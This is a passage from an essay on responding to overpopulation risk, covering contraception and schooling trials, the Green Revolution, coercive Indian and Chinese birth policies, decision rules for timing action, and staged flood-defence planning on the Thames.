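Matlab and Navrongo combined contraceptives with home visits, health care and a good deal of persuasion, so neither shows what contraceptives would do alone. Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, isolated the effect of price. They recruited 14,545 households in 499 villages of rural Burkina Faso, where women have nearly five children on average. Women near 50 randomly chosen health centres received vouchers that made all family planning free for three years, while women near 50 others received vouchers for only 10 per cent off.

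Price looked like an obstacle. An implant, the most popular method, cost about $5 to insert and $4 to remove, and half the people in the countryside live on $250 a year or less. Before the trial, 41 per cent of the women said they wouldn't be able to afford contraception if they wanted it.

Over the three years, 62 per cent of the women in the discount group had a baby. The figure in the free group was 1.7 percentage points lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a fall of more than about four points. Contraceptive use did not rise. About 17 per cent of women in the free group and 14 per cent in the discount group redeemed their vouchers, and most of those who used the free vouchers would apparently have bought contraceptives anyway. The economists extrapolate that thirty years of free access would reduce lifetime fertility by at most about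 a third of a child.

They also tested whether mistaken beliefs kept demand for contraception low. Parents thought on average that 20 in every 100 children would die before the age of five, when the true figure was about 10. If people have extra children as insurance against losing some, learning the truth should make them want fewer. Enumerators showed the true figures to randomly selected households, but parents' beliefs changed little, perhaps because almost 30 per cent of the women had lost a child. In other villages, people held public debates about family size and contraception, or watched a film of such debates, and then voted. People came and stayed to the end, but births did not change.

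The women wanted six children on average, and their husbands wanted nine. Dupas and colleagues conclude that families in this part of the world have many children because they want them, partly for security, since insurance and pensions are scarce.

About 40 per cent of the women did not want to become pregnant soon but were not using a modern method, which family planners call an unmet need. Free vouchers had no significant effect on them either. Some were afraid of side effects, and others may have had no strong objection to another baby. Cohen's figure of more than 200 million women who lack modern contraception is therefore a poor guide to how many births free supplies would prevent.

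The trial covered married women aged 17 to 35, so it provides no evidence about unmarried teenagers. Its three years were too short to observe women who would stop after their fifth or sixth child. All the women also lived in the catchment area of a clinic that usually had contraceptives in stock. Where there is no clinic, opening one could have a larger effect than cutting the price at an existing one.

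### Why the results differ

| Place | What women were offered | Effect on births |
|---|---|---|
| Matlab, Bangladesh | fortnightly home visits, a choice of methods, later child health care | about 15% lower |
| Navrongo, Ghana | resident nurses and male volunteers | about 15% lower, then negligible after expansion |
| Malawi | family planning with counselling, for women who had recently given birth | birth rate fell from 9% to 5% over two years |
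| Ethiopia | contraceptives on credit | no significant effect |
| Burkina Faso | free contraceptives at the clinic | at most slightly lower |

Every programme in the table that clearly reduced births tried to change how many children women wanted as well as their access to contraception. Long before the Burkina Faso trial, Pritchett (1994) had argued in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* that the number of children women want matters far more than access. He compared surveys from dozens of developing countries and found that differences in the number of children women wanted accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in the number they had.

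One objection is that mothers rarely tell an interviewer they regret a child, so a woman with seven may say she wanted seven. Pritchett's result held when he used answers about the future, such as whether women with four children wanted another. In 17 countries with two surveys several years apart, he also found that actual fertility had fallen by 1.08 births and desired fertility by 1.32. If better access to contraceptives had been driving the decline, unwanted births should have fallen instead.

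However, Pritchett's 90 per cent only describes why fertility differs between countries. It would be just as high if women everywhere had one more child than they wanted, and his data come fairly close to that. On his fitted line, women have about four children in a country where they want three, and about 6.7 where they want six. Preventing those unwanted births would matter a great deal to the women, even though it would hardly change how countries rank by fertility.

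He used the same reasoning to explain Matlab, where he put the fall in births at about 25 per cent. By 1994 a woman of 35 could have received more than 300 visits. For each woman of childbearing age, the core services cost about 5 per cent of Bangladesh's income per head, some 35 times the share Asian governments typically spent. Pritchett concluded that births had fallen because the effort was enormous, and that no country was likely to repeat it. Even so, he calculated that doubling family planning budgets in low-income countries would lower their fertility by about half a birth per woman. He considered this small compared with differences of four or five births between countries, but it is also the difference between the UN's main projection and its low one.

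Other researchers thought Pritchett underrated the programmes. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, accepted that social and economic conditions drive fertility but rejected his claim that family planning has little effect. John Bongaarts of the Population Council, cited by the Guttmacher Institute, found in 18 countries that women's success in carrying out their preferences varied with the level of fertility. Programmes can also change the preferences themselves. It was only after nurses moved in that women in Navrongo began to say they wanted to stop having children. Pritchett's method would attribute this kind of change entirely to the women's desires, even though the nurses prompted it.

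Free contraceptives alone will probably save money for women who already use contraception but prevent few births. Frequent visits from someone women trust can prevent more births within a year or two, but they cost much more.

### Girls' schooling

If desired family size matters most, schooling is an obvious way to try to change it. Women with more education have fewer children nearly everywhere. In Ethiopia, 61 per cent of women with no schooling have a child before they are 20, against 16 per cent of women with eight years of schooling, according to the World Economic Forum's *The relationship between women’s education and fertility* (2015). That gap overstates the effect of schooling, because girls who stay in school also tend to have richer parents, and some girls leave because they are pregnant.

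A lottery avoids this problem. In *The Impact of Free Secondary Education*, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer followed 2,064 young people in Ghana who had been admitted to secondary school but could not pay the fees. A lottery gave scholarships to 682 of them. The winners were 27 percentage points more likely to finish secondary school. Over twelve years, the women among them had fewer children than the women who had missed out, and about half as many of their children died in infancy.

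Changes in the law can serve almost as well as a lottery for measuring the effects of schooling. Burundi abolished primary school fees in 2005, and girls just young enough to benefit can usefully be compared with girls slightly too old. Two economists who made this comparison report in Daily Maverick (2025) that the reform raised the eligible girls' education. In Nigeria, a similar comparison found that each extra year of school reduced early births by 0.26 per woman. In a trial in Kenya, cheaper school uniforms reduced both dropping out and teenage childbearing. These reforms may also have changed more than how long girls stayed in school. Free places filled classrooms faster than governments could hire teachers, so a year of school was often worth less after a reform than before it.

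Most of this evidence is about early births, and a woman who has her first child at 21 instead of 18 may still have five. Even so, postponement slows population growth because it lengthens the time between generations. With three surviving daughters for every two mothers, a population grows by about 1.6 per cent a year when mothers give birth at 25 on average, and by about 1.4 per cent when they give birth at 28. A lasting decline requires women to want fewer children, and there is some evidence that schooling has this effect too. Free primary education in Malawi, Uganda and Ethiopia lowered the number of children that women considered ideal. Yet in Malawi the average age at first birth barely changed over twenty years of rising schooling for girls, so the result of a small trial cannot safely be scaled up to a whole country.

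Schooling also takes longer than contraception to have any effect. A girl who starts primary school this year will probably not have her first child for at least twelve years, and population momentum then delays the effect on total numbers by decades more.

### Growing more food

Farm research was already under way while people were still arguing over how to reduce births. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, joined the Mexican government in a programme to improve the country's maize and wheat. The plant pathologist Norman Borlaug arrived the following year and first worked on stem rust, a fungus that ruined wheat harvests. He bred two generations of wheat a year instead of one by growing one crop in the irrigated north-west and a second in the highlands near Mexico City. The wheat that survived in both places also grew well in many others.

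Fertiliser made this wheat so heavy that it fell over. In the 1950s Borlaug's team crossed it with a dwarf variety from Japan, and in 1962 they released short, stiff-stemmed plants that could hold up a much larger head of grain. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, founded in 1960, produced a comparable rice variety in 1966.

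India began planting the seed on a large scale 23 years after the agreement in Mexico. If the work had begun in 1968, when Ehrlich forecast famine for the 1970s, and had taken as long, large-scale planting would have started in 1991.

*Two Blades of Grass* (2021), by Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, estimated what such a delay would have cost. Improved varieties of different crops appeared at different times, and climate and soil determine which crops a country can grow. A country suited to wheat and rice could therefore benefit in the 1960s, while one that depended on cassava had to wait. By comparing such countries, the paper found that the new varieties raised yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have left income per head in the developing world 17 per cent lower in 2010, and the total loss over 45 years would have been $83 trillion, or roughly a year of world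 output.

They also estimate that the delay would have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010. Malthus would have expected the opposite. Fewer children died as harvests improved, but births fell by more as families became richer. Better seeds therefore helped on both sides of the formula, raising A and slowing the growth of N. (The estimate assumes that nobody else would have bred similar plants during those ten years. Someone might have, and then the loss would have been smaller.)

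The new varieties yielded most with plenty of water and fertiliser, and farmers used both heavily. In Punjab, India's main wheat state, free or cheap electricity encouraged farmers to pump groundwater faster than rain replaced it, and the water table has fallen for decades. Nitrogen from fertiliser polluted rivers and wells, pesticides poisoned farm workers, and a few uniform varieties displaced many local ones. This damage is the best evidence for the claim that the Green Revolution only postponed the problem of food supply. But part of it came from subsidies, and governments could have introduced the seeds without them. If the new varieties yield 44 per cent more, growing the same harvest with the old ones would also have taken 44 per cent more land, much of it cleared from forest or grassland.

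### India's sterilisation drive

Some governments thought voluntary measures were too slow. In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his personal campaigns. At the UN's 1974 population conference in Bucharest, the Indian minister Karan Singh had popularised the idea that development is the best contraceptive. But in April 1976 he announced a new policy, saying the country could not wait for development, and allowed states to make sterilisation compulsory.

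No state brought a compulsory sterilisation law into force, but officials coerced people without one. They gave teachers, policemen and clerks quotas of people to bring in for sterilisation, and withheld the pay of those who fell short. Men with several children had to show a sterilisation certificate to get a ration card, a licence or a plot of land. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, near Delhi, before dawn and took men away for vasectomies.

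Doctors in India performed 2.7 million sterilisations in the financial year 1975–76 and 8.3 million in the next. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and hundreds of complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised. Poor and low-caste people suffered most because they depended most on what officials could withhold.

The campaign had little demographic effect. India had about 22 million births a year at the time. Many of the men would have had no more children anyway, so if each of the 11 million operations prevented one birth on average, the campaign prevented about half a year's births. It also did lasting damage to family planning. Voters voted Gandhi out in March 1977, and sterilisations fell below a million the following year, lower than before the emergency. Politicians became wary of the subject and men avoided vasectomy,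 so the programme came to rely on sterilising women. Local sterilisation targets also persisted. In November 2014, at least 13 women died after surgery at a sterilisation camp in Chhattisgarh state.

Indian fertility has since fallen from about five children per woman to about two. Kerala, which relied on schools and clinics, reached that level decades before the northern states where the drive had been harshest.

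### China's one-child policy

China's fertility fell from about 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2.7 in 1979, before the one-child policy began. The government's slogan that decade was "later, longer, fewer", meaning later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Local officials pressured couples heavily, so the decline was not wholly voluntary, but most couples could still have two children.

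The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes in *Just One Child* (2008) how a missile scientist, Song Jian, helped to persuade China's leaders to go further. On a trip to Europe in 1978, Song met researchers who treated population as an engineering system that a government could steer, and encountered the ideas of *The Limits to Growth*. His group in Beijing had access to the missile ministry's computers, while most Chinese social scientists had little more than calculators. The group projected that if women went on having three children each, China's population would pass four billion by 2080. They also used estimates of food, water and other resources to calculate an ideal population of 650 to 700 million, and concluded that the way to reach it was one child per couple.

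The projection's arithmetic was correct, since a population that grows by about 40 per cent each generation will more than triple in a century. The mistake was to treat three children per woman as a level that might last, when the rate had more than halved in the previous ten years and was already below three. The Song group's estimate of the ideal population, like other estimates of carrying capacity, depended on its assumptions. Leaders who wanted to raise income per head by 2000 were already inclined to be strict, so Song may have given them a justification for a strict policy more than the idea for one.

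In September 1980 China's Communist Party asked its members to have only one child, and provinces turned this into rules for everyone. By official figures, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions in 1983. As late as June 2012, officials in Shaanxi forced a woman seven months pregnant to have an abortion after her family failed to pay a fine of 40,000 yuan. Many couples who wanted a son aborted female fetuses, and by 2010 about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with the usual 105 or so. The census that year found around 13 million people without official registration, many of them children born outside the rules. Unregistered people had trouble getting schooling and medical care.

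Chinese officials have long said that the country's birth policies prevented 400 million births. The one-child rule alone can hardly have done that. China had roughly 700 million births between 1980 and 2015. For the rule to have prevented another 400 million, fertility without it would have had to average about three children per woman over those 35 years, which is more than Chinese women were having in 1979.

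In 2017 the demographer Daniel Goodkind defended a figure of about that size, estimating that China's population in 2015 was 360 to 520 million smaller than it would otherwise have been. His estimate covers all the birth programmes since the early 1970s, and it depends on which countries one uses to judge what would have happened without them. If Thailand is the comparison, the one-child rule achieved very little, because Thai fertility fell from 4.3 births per woman in 1975 to 2.2 in 1987, by Pritchett's figures, without any legal limit on births.

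From 1985 the Chinese county of Yicheng, in Shanxi province, let couples have two children if they married late and waited several years between births. Its population grew more slowly than China's as a whole between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, and its ratio of boys to girls stayed closer to normal. One county is weak evidence, but the result counts against the view that the stricter one-child rule was necessary.

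China's fertility dropped below replacement in the early 1990s, but the one-child policy lasted until the end of 2015. A large bureaucracy existed to enforce it, and local governments had come to depend on the fines. The state allowed two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births fell from about 17.9 million in 2016 to about 7.9 million in 2025. The government now pays parents for each young child. The UN projects that China will have 633 million people in 2100, slightly below the range Song's group considered ideal.

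### Foreign support and the change at Cairo

Foreigners encouraged both campaigns. In the 1960s, President Lyndon Johnson held back food shipments to India, partly to press its government on farming and birth control. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have helped with a proposal to forcibly sterilise Indian fathers of three or more children. The World Bank lent money for India's population programme in the 1970s. Its president, Robert McNamara, visited in November 1976, near the height of the sterilisation drive, and praised the government's political will. The UN Population Fund began a $50 million programme in China in 1980. In 1983 the first UN Population Award went jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister then running China's mass sterilisations. The economist Theodore Schultz, who had advised on the award, asked the UN to dissociate him from it.

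Few of these outsiders ordered anyone to use force, but they believed a catastrophe was close, measured success in births prevented, and gave money and prestige to governments that reported large numbers. An official under the same pressure has a strong incentive to stop asking whether the people on his list have agreed.

In September 1994, 179 governments met in Cairo and adopted a different approach. In their programme of action, they called on states to provide reproductive health care, educate girls and let couples and individuals decide how many children to have, and they rejected quotas for family planning workers. Looking back, Pritchett sees the conference as an explicit break with programmes driven by population targets. He argues that supplying more contraceptives could not have slowed population growth much until people wanted fewer children, and that pursuing targets anyway led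 to the abuses in China and India.

India dropped its national contraceptive targets in 1996, but other governments were not bound to do the same. In the late 1990s Peru's health service sterilised more than 250,000 women, many of them poor and indigenous, and thousands say they never gave proper consent. President Alberto Fujimori had presented the programme as a way to offer reproductive choice.

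Bangladesh had already shown that a very poor country could reduce fertility without such methods. The demographers Caldwell and Caldwell (1992), in *What does the Matlab fertility experience really show?*, stressed that Bangladesh's fertility had fallen without the official duress seen elsewhere in Asia. In Matlab as a whole, fertility fell from more than six children per woman in 1976 to 3.2 in 1995.

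### Measures worth having if the danger never comes

The case for farm research is the strongest. Higher yields make people richer whether the world's population peaks at 9 billion or at nearly 11 billion, and raising them doesn't require persuading anyone to have a smaller family. New crop varieties would do more good if they needed less water and nitrogen, since the first high-yield varieties led to shortages of clean water. Research can fail, and a breeding programme that starts now may offer farmers little before the 2040s.

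Secondary scholarships for girls are worth funding because the girls learn more and their children are more likely to survive. They cost far more per person than a contraceptive implant, and a funder who counted only births prevented by 2050 would probably reject them. Rejecting them would be a mistake if the alternative was a programme like Burkina Faso's, which prevented hardly any births.

Contraception belongs on the list because it lets women decide when to have children, and it does the most good when offered by a health service that also keeps children alive. The vouchers in Burkina Faso saved poor women money, and tentative evidence suggests they reduced violence between spouses. J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso* describes access to reproductive care as a human right but "no silver bullet" for development. Barham and colleagues' results are a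 reason not to promise women that smaller families will make them healthier or richer in old age.

Someone who also wants slower population growth in West Africa should probably look at why parents there want six children. Dupas and colleagues suggest reducing poverty and expanding social protection, so that people depend less on their children in old age. Their trial did not test these measures, which would be a good subject for the next one.

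Compulsion fails even if overpopulation is a serious threat. India's drive prevented few births and discredited the programme that might have prevented more, and China enforced its rule for more than twenty years after fertility fell below replacement. Voluntary programmes can also put pressure on people through staff quotas, payments that a hungry person cannot refuse, or clinics that will insert an implant but not remove it. The vouchers in Burkina Faso covered both insertion and removal, and any funder can require the same.

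## Deciding whether to act now or wait

Farm research and girls' scholarships are worth paying for whether or not overpopulation ever becomes a crisis, so a funder has little reason to delay them. Timing is harder to decide for measures meant mainly to prevent the crisis, such as extending Matlab's fortnightly home visits to a whole country.

### A rule for comparing the two

Suppose a danger has a probability p of being real and, if real, would do harm H. Acting now costs C and averts a share a of that harm. If the danger is a false alarm, early action may also do damage F. A funder who waits spends D only after a clear signal that the danger is real, and then averts a share b of the harm.

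value of acting now = p·a·H − C − (1 − p)·F

value of waiting = p·(b·H − D)

Acting now uses resources whether or not the danger is real, while the losses from waiting arise only if it is. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when late action is more expensive and less effective.

Acting early can be better than waiting even when a danger is probably not real. For example, a danger might have a one-in-ten chance of being real and do 1,000 units of harm if it is. Early action costs 20 units, averts 60 per cent of the harm, and does no other damage if the alarm is false. Late action is taken only if the danger proves real, costs 50 units and averts 20 per cent of the harm. The expected value of acting now is 0.1 × 600 − 20 = 40, while that of waiting is 0.1 × (200 − 50) = 15.

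| Inputs | Acting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 15 | act |
| Late action averts half the harm (b = 0.5) | 40 | 45 | wait |
| Early action does damage in a false alarm (F = 30) | 13 | 15 | wait |
| The danger is less likely (p = 0.04) | 4 | 6 | wait |

If the other inputs are as in the first row, acting now is better whenever p is above about 4.4 per cent. Two people who put p at 6 per cent and 30 per cent can therefore agree to act now without agreeing on p.

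How much a population measure can still achieve if it is delayed depends mainly on how long it takes to work. Measures that work through birth rates achieve little if they start late, because population momentum delays their effect. Relief for a single failed harvest can still work if it starts late, since grain can arrive within months. The same funder might sensibly pay for contraception early and wait before shipping food.

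F is easy to misjudge because it covers only harm that follows if the forecast was wrong, such as public distrust of the next warning. China's one-child policy was a response to a false alarm, but the suffering of women forced to have abortions belongs in C, because they would have been harmed even if the forecast had been right. For farm research F is negative, because better crops make people richer even if no famine was coming. If that benefit is worth 30, acting now is worth 67 instead of 40.

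### Poor signals and distant costs

The rule assumes that the signal always appears if the danger is real and never appears otherwise. Suppose instead that it appears 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. Each false signal leads the funder to waste the 50 units that late action costs. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 150 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 50, or 7.5, half as much as before.

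Signals of overpopulation are likely to be at least as unreliable. The rise in undernutrition after 2017 might have been the start of a lasting food shortage or a temporary result of a pandemic and several wars. A funder who had promised to act on a clear signal would still have been debating which explanation was right.

The rule also leaves out discounting, which favours waiting because early action is paid for sooner. Suppose the harm is 60 years away and a funder who waits would pay for late action in 40 years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, acting now is worth 13 and waiting about 8. At 2 per cent, acting now is worth about −2 and waiting about 4, so waiting becomes the better choice.

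It can be worth paying for better information before choosing. A funder who could learn today whether the danger was real would act only if it was, which would be worth 0.1 × (600 − 20), or 58. That is 18 more than acting without knowing, so the funder should pay up to 18 units for the answer. If F is 30, the answer is worth up to 43, because the best choice without it is worth only 15. No census can settle the question, but better data are especially valuable when acting by mistake would do a lot of damage.

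### Option value

Option value is the gain from delaying a costly or irreversible choice until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea into environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD uses Arrow and Fisher's more precise term, "quasi-option value", for the value of the information that a delay brings.

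Suppose a government could dam a wild valley. The dam would provide 40 units of benefit to the present generation and 60 to the next. Left wild, the valley is worth nothing to the present generation, and the next is equally likely to value it at 150 or at zero. Building the dam now is worth 100, and a promise never to build it is worth 75 on average, so the government seems to have good reason to build.

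The government could also wait a generation and build only if people turn out not to value the valley. That gives an even chance of 150 or 60, an average of 105. Waiting is the best choice even though the present generation gets nothing from it. If the government waited but learned nothing, it could do no better than 75, so the quasi-option value is 105 minus 75, or 30.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whatever the government decided. Some information about population does arrive that way, such as the next census. But Dupas and colleagues had to hand out vouchers to learn that free contraceptives barely change birth rates in rural Burkina Faso. Where learning depends on acting, the same reasoning supports a small trial now rather than a delay.

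Option value does not always favour protecting nature. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared option value with work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on business investment. A company that cannot resell a factory has a reason to delay building it, and a government has the same reason to delay an expensive programme if it cannot recover the money. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the losses it is meant to prevent.

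Both waiting and acting on population can cause irreversible losses. Waiting can let species go extinct and drain aquifers that take thousands of years to refill. Acting can also do permanent harm, since sterilisation often cannot be reversed and people who had no children because of a limit on births cannot have them in old age. A funder who counts only one kind of loss will always reach the same conclusion, either that action is urgent or that it is wise to wait. Measures that people can easily stop or undo, such as contraceptive implants with free removal, allow early action with much less risk of irreversible harm.

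### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, we should take protective measures against a serious threat before we have scientific proof of it. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under the decision rule, too, acting now can be right when p is only one in ten. The words "cost-effective" also allow us to take C and F into account.

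Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters can show that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Applied to population, it would forbid both letting numbers grow, which might end in famine, and trying to reduce births, which might lead to coercion or an unstoppable decline. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives clear advice because they notice some risks and overlook others.

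Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that it is meant for threats whose probability nobody can estimate, where a calculation like the one above only looks precise. They are right that p is often a guess, but a guess can still be useful when the funder only needs to know whether p is above or below 4.4 per cent. A funder who refuses to guess cannot tell which of two opposite dangers deserves the precaution. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophic risks, and thought it could be worth paying to keep options open when a harm might be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports a similar position, if the funder also applies it to the harms of the remedy.

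### Collingridge's dilemma

Keeping options open gets harder as time passes. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes this difficulty. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. In the decision rule, p becomes clearer while b falls.

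Population growth becomes harder to slow while people are still arguing about whether it is a problem, because momentum builds in the meantime. Population policies can also become harder to change before it is clear whether they are needed. In 1980 China's leaders could have chosen a milder rule than the one-child policy without much trouble, but few people could prove then that fertility would fall anyway. By the time this was clear, local governments had come to rely on the fines for breaking the rule.

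The dilemma is more severe for some problems than for others. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, and later in spray cans, for decades when chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments still agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the ozone layer is recovering. The phase-out was easier because there were few manufacturers and they could make substitutes. Neither condition applies to family size, so the ozone case, though encouraging, does not justify waiting for a similar warning about population.

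Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct, since we cannot reliably predict which ones will be mistakes. This favours many small clinics over a national bureaucracy with its own courts and revenue.

### What kind of work to do first

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) starts with a reason to wait that Ord calls nearsightedness, which is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends a decade making AI safer may find that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have solved it anyway. Someone who designed rationing schemes in the early 1970s for the famines Ehrlich forecast would have been in a similar position.

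Three other kinds of work are worth more if done early. The first, which Ord calls course setting, is checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing it if not. The second is self-improvement, such as training people or making an organisation less likely to collapse. The third is growth, in which early work produces more money or workers later. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation doubles in two or three decades, and Ord thinks an early hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of later work.

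He suggests that, because of nearsightedness, direct research could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much now as later. These are guesses, but if both are right, choosing the right kind of early work could matter a hundred times more than working a little harder.

Ord warns that a movement that grows too quickly may change its values or fall apart. The history of population programmes suggests another danger, because the campaign for smaller families became rich and influential while it still measured success by births prevented. More course setting beforehand might have spared many people in India and China a good deal of suffering.

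Ord also considers "serial depth", his term for work that has to be done in stages, as when builders must finish the first storey of a skyscraper before starting the second. He is less sure how much this matters, since the business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most. Crop breeding, such as Borlaug's work on wheat, is a better example for population, because breeders have to grow one generation of plants before they can cross the next. Direct work of that kind has to start early, even if some of it turns out to be misdirected.

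### Dangers that may come early

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. His advice would be less useful if the danger came sooner, because recruits might still be in training when it arrived. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that people should put more effort into early dangers than their probability alone would justify. Only people working now can prepare for a danger that arrives in 2035, while many others will be able to work on one that arrives in 2080.

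His argument depends on diminishing returns. If nobody knows whether a problem will take ten researcher-years to solve or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra year is worth a hundred times as much in the first case. This gives a formula for comparing an early danger, S, with a later one, L:

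value of extra work on S ÷ value of extra work on L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each danger, n is how useful today's work would be against it, and r is the total work people will do on it before it arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates about AI, counting the next twenty years as "soon" and the fifty after that as "later". Their median answers for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on AI arriving soon was worth about three times as much as extra work on AI arriving later, although they considered the early arrival much less likely.

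A second model assumes that work done now attracts further work, and that the total keeps growing exponentially until the danger arrives. The amount of past work then matters instead of the eventual total. The colleagues thought people had done about three times as much work on the later danger, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later danger is about one and a half times as valuable.

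Only five to eight people supplied each estimate, and they disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest answers in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt says that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and he concludes only that people may be neglecting early dangers. The formula also leaves out how well people would cope without the extra work. A later essay, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, argues that institutions would probably respond better if AI came later, because change would be slower.

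The same reasoning applies to population because its dangers also have different dates. Suppose a region has a 4 per cent chance of a severe water shortage by 2040 and a 20 per cent chance of one between 2040 and 2080. If ten times as much work will have gone into preventing the later shortage, and today's work is equally useful against both, an extra dollar aimed at the early shortage does twice as much good as one aimed at the later. But the funder should not announce that a shortage by 2040 is likely. Cotton-Barratt warns that a campaign that seems too sure of an early date will look silly if nothing happens by then, and may make people ignore the more likely later danger.

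### How London plans for a rising sea

A funder can commit to a programme in stages, as London's flood defences show. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that shuts storm tides out of the city, and its supporting walls and banks took 30 years to plan and build after the floods of 1953. Waiting for the next flood before acting would therefore be reckless, but building for the worst possible rise in sea level would cost billions and might be unnecessary.

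The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, tries to avoid both mistakes. It assumes that the sea will rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but can adapt to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how the planners decide when to act:

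1. Choose an indicator that they can measure, such as sea level or the number of times the barrier closes each year.
2. Set a threshold, the value at which the present defences will no longer be good enough.
3. Choose a response, such as raising the river walls, and estimate its lead time.
4. Predict when the indicator will reach the threshold, and count back by the lead time to find the latest safe date for a decision.
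5. Allow for uncertainty by moving that date earlier.

Closures of the Thames Barrier show why a threshold can matter long before a disaster. Each closure wears the barrier and leaves less time for maintenance, so a barrier that closes too often may fail when London needs it. Raising the walls upstream reduces closures by letting the gates stay open on higher tides. In 2008 Ramsbottom and Reeder used a limit of 70 closures a year, but the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) gives an average of 50. The lower limit brought the date for action closer, even without any change in the sea.

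The sea was also rising faster. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. An update normally keeps the planned height of the walls and changes only the date by which they must reach it.

The first full update, in 2023, brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also brought forward the deadline for deciding how to replace or improve the barrier from 2050 to 2040, so that the new defence could be working by 2070. The agency increased the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between ten and fifteen. It kept every option for the barrier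 open because their estimated costs and benefits had become more similar.

Keeping options open takes some early spending. Ramsbottom and Reeder recommend building flood wall foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later, and ask planning authorities to protect land that a future defence might need. Protecting land is a much smaller commitment than building a barrier, but without protection the land could be built on long before anyone decides whether a barrier should go there.

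Officials have told ministers that the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates are closing more often than expected, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Greenwich Wire (2026). IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives the cost as at least £20 billion. The 2023 plan allowed 30 years between the decision and a working defence. If a replacement still takes that long, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030, and part of that period has already passed.

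The plan has not failed, since monitoring has revealed the problem decades before the barrier is expected to wear out. But regular reviews do not guarantee enough time, so a funder should probably take the fifth step, moving the date earlier to allow for uncertainty, more seriously than seems necessary.

### A staged plan for population work

Population growth is harder to plan for than flooding on the Thames. Ramsbottom and Reeder say that the estuary's dense development simplifies their task by leaving few choices. A tide gauge is also more reliable than a census that may have missed whole villages. Still, a funder could apply the same method country by country, starting with measures that would be useful even if the alarm proved false and adding others only when an indicator reaches its trigger level.

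| Indicator | Trigger | Response | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who will reach school age within six years | more than local schools can teach | build classrooms and train teachers | 5 years |
| Women who ask a clinic for contraception and leave without it | over 10 per cent for a year | improve supplies and staffing | 1–2 years |
| Grain harvest per head, averaged over five years | lower than ten years earlier | expand crop breeding and advice to farmers | 15–25 years |
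| Depth of groundwater in grain regions | likely to fall beyond the reach of local pumps within 30 years | limit pumping and breed crops that need less water | 10–20 years |
| UN projection of the world's peak population | above 11 billion in two successive editions | review the whole plan | 1 year |

These triggers are starting points, and someone with local knowledge might well change them. The table omits total population because it responds to a change in fertility decades late. It also omits the share of people who are undernourished, which measures harm that has already begun and is therefore a good trigger for relief but a poor one for prevention. A falling harvest per head can also mean that a country has started to earn its living in other ways and import food, so that trigger should lead to a quick inquiry before any more spending.

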